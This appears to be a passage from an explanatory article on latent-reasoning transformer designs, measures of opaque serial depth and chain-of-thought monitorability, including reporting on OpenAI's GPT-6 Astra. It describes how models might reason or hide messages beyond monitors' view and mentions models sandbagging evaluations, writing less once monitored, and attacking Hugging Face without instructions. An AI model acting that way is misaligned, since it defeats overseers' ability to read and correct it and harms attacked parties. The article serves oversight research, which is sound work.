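| LRT with one thought token | 0.783 | 0.742 | 1.05× |

One thought token recovered 83% and 95% of the gain from doubling the LRT's layers, with about 48% fewer parameters. The abstract on Microsoft's page for the paper gives lower figures, 67% and 81%. For the 16-layer model, the abstract's figure matches the paper's result when every training batch used a thought token, while the higher figure comes from training that sometimes left the token out.

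With eight times as much text, the doubled stack's lead over the thought-token model grew from 0.003 to 0.006 bits per byte. Extra layers can store more knowledge, which may explain part of the increase.

Huang, He and colleagues tested whether the link between words matters by keeping the thought tokens but not feeding their final states into the next word. The 16-layer model's error rose from 0.783 to 0.792, about two-thirds of the gap between the full model and PonderLM-2, an earlier design with thought tokens but no such link. Using more thought tokens than in training made the model's predictions worse, much as extra loops can in a looped transformer.

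The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues transforms its final state and feeds it back into the first layer along with the token just written. The token acts as a gate that determines how much of each entry of the transformed state enters the layer. Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, one of the largest solved 68.1% of GSM8K problems with the feedback switched off and 70.7% with it on. Running the prompt through the model a second time, with feedback, raised this to 73.1%.

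An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text scored 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens scored 70.1%. The feedback model's main training used as much computation as 600 billion tokens of ordinary training, so a fair baseline would fall between those two. Switching on the feedback within one model added 2.6 points, but that comparison leaves out the extra training computation, and the gain over a fair baseline would be smaller.

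Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter solutions with the feedback on, as one would expect if hidden states carried some of the intermediate results. The effect was weaker after tuning on solutions that spell out every step.

### How long the unwritten path gets

These designs differ greatly in how many dependent steps they can take without passing information through a generated token. The table counts these steps in layers, as before, for a model with L = 32 layers and T = 1,000 tokens. For the full-bandwidth transformer, T counts only generated tokens, because the model normally processes the prompt without feedback.

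| Design | What moves forward besides the written token | Longest unwritten path | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Results of lower layers | L | 32 |
| COCONUT with six thoughts | Final state, before the answer | 7L | 224 |
| Recurrent Transformer | Each layer's own output | L + T − 1 | 1,031 |
| LRT | Final state | T × L | 32,000 |
| LRT with one thought token | Final state | 2T × L | 64,000 |
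| Full-bandwidth transformer | Final state | (T + 1) × L | 32,032 |

A model can have a long path without performing a long calculation. Oncescu and colleagues found that influence tends to fade along longer chains in the Recurrent Transformer. The LRT and the full-bandwidth transformer also learn from much shorter chains than they can form in use. To keep training parallel, both run the whole text through the model a few times, and each pass takes its feedback from the previous one. With three passes, a final state can affect the input at most two tokens later through this feedback. The full-bandwidth model stayed stable over much longer chains when some of its training used three passes, but a version trained with at most two became unstable.

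Wang and colleagues also tested how well a few parallel passes could reproduce the states from real generation. They took four written solutions to math problems, averaging 420 tokens, and rebuilt the cache from the text. Three passes reproduced the keys and values with an error of about 1.2%, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. A single pass that used the recorded hidden states still had an error of about 1% because of rounding.

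A calculation 3L layers deep therefore nearly reproduced states whose longest path was more than 400L layers. On these texts, the long chain of hidden states added very little to what the written words and a few passes determined. Four solutions are a small sample, however, and averaging could hide a rare step that depends on a long chain. The model may also make little use of long chains because it was trained on short ones, in which case a model trained on longer chains might use them.

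*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes training of that kind. Its design has 48 encoder layers, which process known text in parallel, and 48 decoder layers, which carry their final state and recent keys and values through every token of the prompt and the reply. The training signal would go back through the whole sequence. After t tokens, the path through the decoder is 48t layers long, or 48,000 layers for 1,000 tokens. Zhang presents this as a design and says that gains in reasoning and hardware efficiency "remain to be established".

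## How much unwritten serial computation deployed models perform

Layer counts are enough to compare simple designs, but deployed models contain parts that don't divide neatly into layers, and companies often keep their designs secret. The amount of unwritten serial computation matters for safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that a transformer's written text serves as its working memory, so any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through words that a monitor can read. How long the chain must be depends on how much the model can compute between written tokens.

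### Counting operations between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure unwritten serial computation with a graph of elementary operations. Each operation combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Arrows connect each operation to the ones that use its result. When a model generates text, the graph contains a copy of the whole network for every token, and each copy's output feeds into the later copies. Some points in the graph, such as the written tokens, count as readable. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable points that doesn't pass through another readable point.

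Many graphs can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest. It also limits the graph's size, because otherwise a table with a stored answer for every possible input would make any model count as shallow. Finding the shallowest graph for a real network is practically impossible, but the depth of any graph that computes the same function is an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate such a bound by adding up the operations along the longest path through the network as its programmers wrote it.

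A small example network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, which takes two steps. In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output needs one step for multiplication and two for addition. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 serial steps.

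Pairs of numbers can be added in parallel, so a sum of 4,096 numbers takes only 12 rounds, and even a very wide layer needs fairly few serial steps. Text length has little effect for the same reason. The bound for the smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which has one billion parameters, is 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T steps for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text adds eight steps. At the longest text each model accepts, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for this model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

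Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand. They also wrote a program that takes seconds instead of hours but gives bounds about 28% higher, because it misses some ways to merge steps. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights on each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The two models use about the same number of parameters per token, and the researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

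### Which points count as readable

Which points count as readable can change the result far more than any of these details. A long chain of hidden states, each passed from one token to the next, adds no depth if those states count as readable, but adds depth with every state if they don't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether someone who sees only that point can answer questions about the computation, such as whether the prompt contained a hint or how the model reached a correct answer. The other is to look at what training rewarded at that point. Training to predict human text pushes a model to use words as people do, but later training that rewards only correct answers weakens that pressure.

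Sheffield and colleagues, at the research group Redwood Research, turned the second approach into a stricter rule. A set of output points counts as readable only if it meets four conditions:

1. The model first learned to imitate human-understandable material at these points, such as text, code or images.
2. Developers have not expanded the possible outputs beyond that material. This excludes continuous thoughts, which are vectors, and new symbols that have no meaning in human language.
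3. Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. This excludes feeding in a mixture of several tokens' embeddings, for example.
4. Training does not send gradients back through the tokens as if they were adjustable numbers.

The third condition rules out systems that only seem to reason in words. Without it, a company could train one model to translate hidden states into long passages of text and another to translate the passages back, so the text would only be a code for the hidden state. The fourth condition still allows reinforcement learning, because its training signal starts at the token the model chose and doesn't pass back through that token from later steps.

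Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth (natural-language-rooted node-separated depth). A company can calculate it before training a model, because it depends only on the model's design, the planned training method and how the model will run. But it counts written reasoning as readable even if later training makes that reasoning garbled or misleading. Sheffield and colleagues also worry that a model trained on the outputs of a deeper model could pick up skills such as hiding messages in its text. They ask companies to disclose this kind of training.

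They considered stricter alternatives. One was a rule that the reasoning must stay legible, but this would encourage companies to train it to look like clean English, which could make it less faithful to the model's actual thinking. Another was to reword the reasoning after every few steps and check that the model still performs as well, since rewording should destroy a hidden code. Neither test can be run before the model is trained. A limit on the number of bits would avoid judgments about meaning, but it would allow the new symbols that the second condition excludes.

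### The bound for Gemma 3 1B

Sheffield and colleagues also changed the elementary operation to any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns one 32-bit number, and they allowed a graph at most 10²⁶ of these operations. Under this definition, the small example network above has a depth of 1 instead of 9, because it has a single input and a single output. A large network's depth doesn't shrink to 1 in this way, because each output depends on thousands of numbers.

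Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens. One such attention part has the following depth:

| Step | Depth |
|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values from 1,152 numbers | 10 |
| Multiply a query by a key, entry by entry, and add up 256 products | 9 |
| Rescale the scores and apply the exponential function | 2 |
| Compute the weighted sum over 512 tokens | 10 |
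| Divide by the total weight | 1 |
| Combine the results of the attention heads | 10 |
| Normalize and add the update to the residual stream | 3 |
| Total | 45 |

Adding 1,152 numbers in pairs would normally take 11 rounds. The first step takes only 10 because Gemma's numbers have 16 bits, so two fit into each 32-bit input and the first round can combine four numbers at once.

The feed-forward part adds 28, for a total of 73 per layer. In the other four layers, attention covers up to 32,768 tokens, which takes six more rounds of addition, so these layers have a depth of 79. Choosing the next token from the final state adds 32. The bound for the model is

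22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model is 4,490, or 2.3 times as high. The gap comes entirely from the counting rules and from how thoroughly each group merged steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both.

### Ordinary, looped and recurrent designs

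For an ordinary transformer with L layers, residual vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 1,976, close to the detailed bound. The table applies it to the 32-layer model and 1,000 tokens from the earlier path-counting example, with 4,096 numbers per vector.

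| Design | How depth grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | With layers, and slowly with width and text length | 2,400 |
| The same stack looped twice | In proportion to the number of loops | 4,800 |
| Classical recurrent network with 32 layers | With layers plus tokens | About 13,400 |
| Transformer with 1,000 continuous thoughts | With layers times thoughts | About 2.4 million |

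The recurrent network has 1,031 updates on its longest path. Each update takes 12 rounds to add up 4,096 weighted numbers and one more to combine the old state with the new input, so the network's depth is 13 × 1,031 = 13,403. If the transformer ran its stack six times, its depth would be 14,400, more than the recurrent network's on this text. A looped design can therefore be deeper than a token-recurrent one.

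A model's memory can affect how much unwritten serial computation it performs more than its network does. If the model saves hidden vectors, reads them in a later session, processes them and saves the result, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cannot bound this computation in terms of layers and text length. Summaries and messages written in ordinary text don't add to it, even when many agents exchange them.

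### Slow growth in open models

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000. Across open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active on each token, so ten times as many active parameters come with about 1.8 times the depth. They calculate that depth grows 22% per year, doubling about every three and a half years, by combining this trend with a standard rule for how model size should grow with training computation and an estimate that training computation grows fivefold each year. Developers have instead obtained longer computations by letting models write more.

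Two recent models stand out. Kimi-K3 is deeper per layer because it uses a kind of linear recurrence, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, with a depth of 100 each time, for a total depth of 12,200. But each repetition works on only 16 numbers and uses no trained weights, so it can't do meaningful reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting this depth a flaw in their measure. The longest path that avoids the procedure is only 25% shorter, because other operations run alongside it.

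All these figures are upper limits set by a model's design. A model may use far fewer dependent steps than its computational graph contains, as the experiments on effective depth suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that readable tokens are only snapshots of a computation, and that someone can read them without knowing the algorithm.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The measure became relevant to a commercial product in early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) says the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who said the technique was recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is an informal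 name for reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, treats the looping as fact and writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. Kahn is paraphrasing them, but this is the closest the coverage comes to a confirmation from OpenAI.

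Pachocki also promised more details about the architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a long chapter on monitorability, which includes tests under ordinary conditions and tests in which the model has a reason to evade a monitor. Three days later, Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. On 9 September, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors". Sheffield and colleagues also relied on press reports for the claim that Astra may loop, and on Pachocki's post for its depth.

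If Pachocki counted every unreadable path in his figure, Astra can't be passing a hidden state through the whole stack from token to token, because this would make it hundreds or thousands of times as deep as GPT-4 over a long answer. It could still be a stack of GPT-4's depth that runs twice, or an ordinary stack with twice as many layers. The figure also depends on the counting method, since two careful bounds for Gemma 3 1B differ by more than a factor of two.

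GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is not Astra's immediate predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the rate they estimate for open models, a threefold increase in depth would take more than five years. Even that increase would be very small compared with the increase from continuous thought.

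### The case against a first step

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Many critics were less worried about the factor of two than about what would follow. According to Kahn, several experts feared that Astra would make looping normal and that competitors would copy and extend the technique until none of a model's reasoning was visible, though they did not think looping necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was concerned even if OpenAI itself goes no further.

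Looping makes this kind of gradual extension easier because a developer can deepen the model without adding layers. The reasoning doesn't stop being monitorable at any particular number of loops. Hashim reports that some people therefore want a norm against any step, however small, that trades monitorability for performance.

Critics also had a recent example of monitoring being useful. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could learn what had happened. Sheffield and colleagues argue that plans such as setting up an unauthorized copy of a model probably take many dependent steps, some of which a shallow model would have to write down but a deep one could perform without writing. They accept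 that a model can do some kinds of harm without much reasoning.

OpenAI answered that it cares deeply about monitoring written reasoning and is working to strengthen it. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has also warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Constantin adds that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models can be monitored. The European Union's code of practice for AI models calls for developers to send such a report to the EU's AI Office.

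*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI study that Pachocki co-wrote, partly supports and partly complicates his answer. It examined how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write, both indirect signs of monitorability. Models that predicted text better were also better at unwritten reasoning, which supports the view that monitoring will get harder even without new designs. But some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning.

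### Mathematics without written working

Evaluators can test a model's unwritten reasoning without knowing its design. They tell the model to give only the answer and estimate how long a person would need for the hardest problems it can solve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this approach in its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026.

Without writing out a solution, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on the study. The same report gives a limit of about 6 minutes for the models that AISI had tested before. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the models took.

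This large jump shows that a model can now do a good deal of mathematics without leaving a record. It doesn't show that Astra's written reasoning is usually incomplete, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may still write them out when it has the chance. What a model writes also depends on the circumstances, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

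AISI's other results suggest that looping doesn't fully explain declining oversight. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Recent models were generally better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models. These findings fit Pachocki's view that architecture is only one cause, but they don't show how much architecture contributed to Astra's result.

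### More steps, or better use of the same steps

A model may score higher on mathematics problems solved without written steps because its network is deeper or because it uses a better method at the same depth. Suppose three models have to follow a chain of links. Two follow one link per layer. The third works in rounds of two layers, and each round doubles the distance covered.

| Model | Layers | Method | Longest chain |
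|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | One link per layer | 30 |
| B | 60 | One link per layer | 60 |
| C | 30 | Doubling | 32,768 |

On a test with chains of up to 60 links, models B and C get full marks and model A doesn't. B has twice as many layers as A, while C has the same number as A, but readers can't tell this from the scores.

The same problem affects the jump from 6 to 40 minutes, a factor of about 6.7. Suppose human minutes were proportional to the number of steps in a problem. A model that carries out one step per layer would then need 6.7 times as many layers, far more than the two- or threefold increase that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. But a model that uses the doubling method would need only three more rounds, or six more layers, and it might need no more if an earlier model already had those six layers but had not learned the method. We therefore can't infer from the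 size of the jump how much deeper Astra is.

The time a person takes is also only a rough guide to the number of steps. A student may spend half an hour looking for a trick that a model recognizes at once from similar problems in its training data. The model may also try several approaches in parallel, which takes more computation but no more depth. Training alone can matter too, since depth-grown models solved more reasoning problems than ordinary models with the same architecture.

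How evaluators obtain the answers also adds uncertainty. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model may not use its full ability when asked for an immediate answer, or may deliberately do badly. Fine-tuning it on similar problems could bring out that ability, but could also teach it something new. An improvement between two models might therefore reflect a greater tendency to attempt hard problems without written reasoning, rather than a greater ability to solve them.

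A more informative experiment would change the depth and keep the weights the same. Developers can do this with a looped model by running the same problems with fewer loops. If the score fell much more on long problems than on short ones, the extra loops would probably be performing steps that the long problems need. But the model would have to be trained with varying numbers of loops, or it might fail because it had never run with fewer. For Astra, only OpenAI could run this test, and only if the reports of looping are correct.
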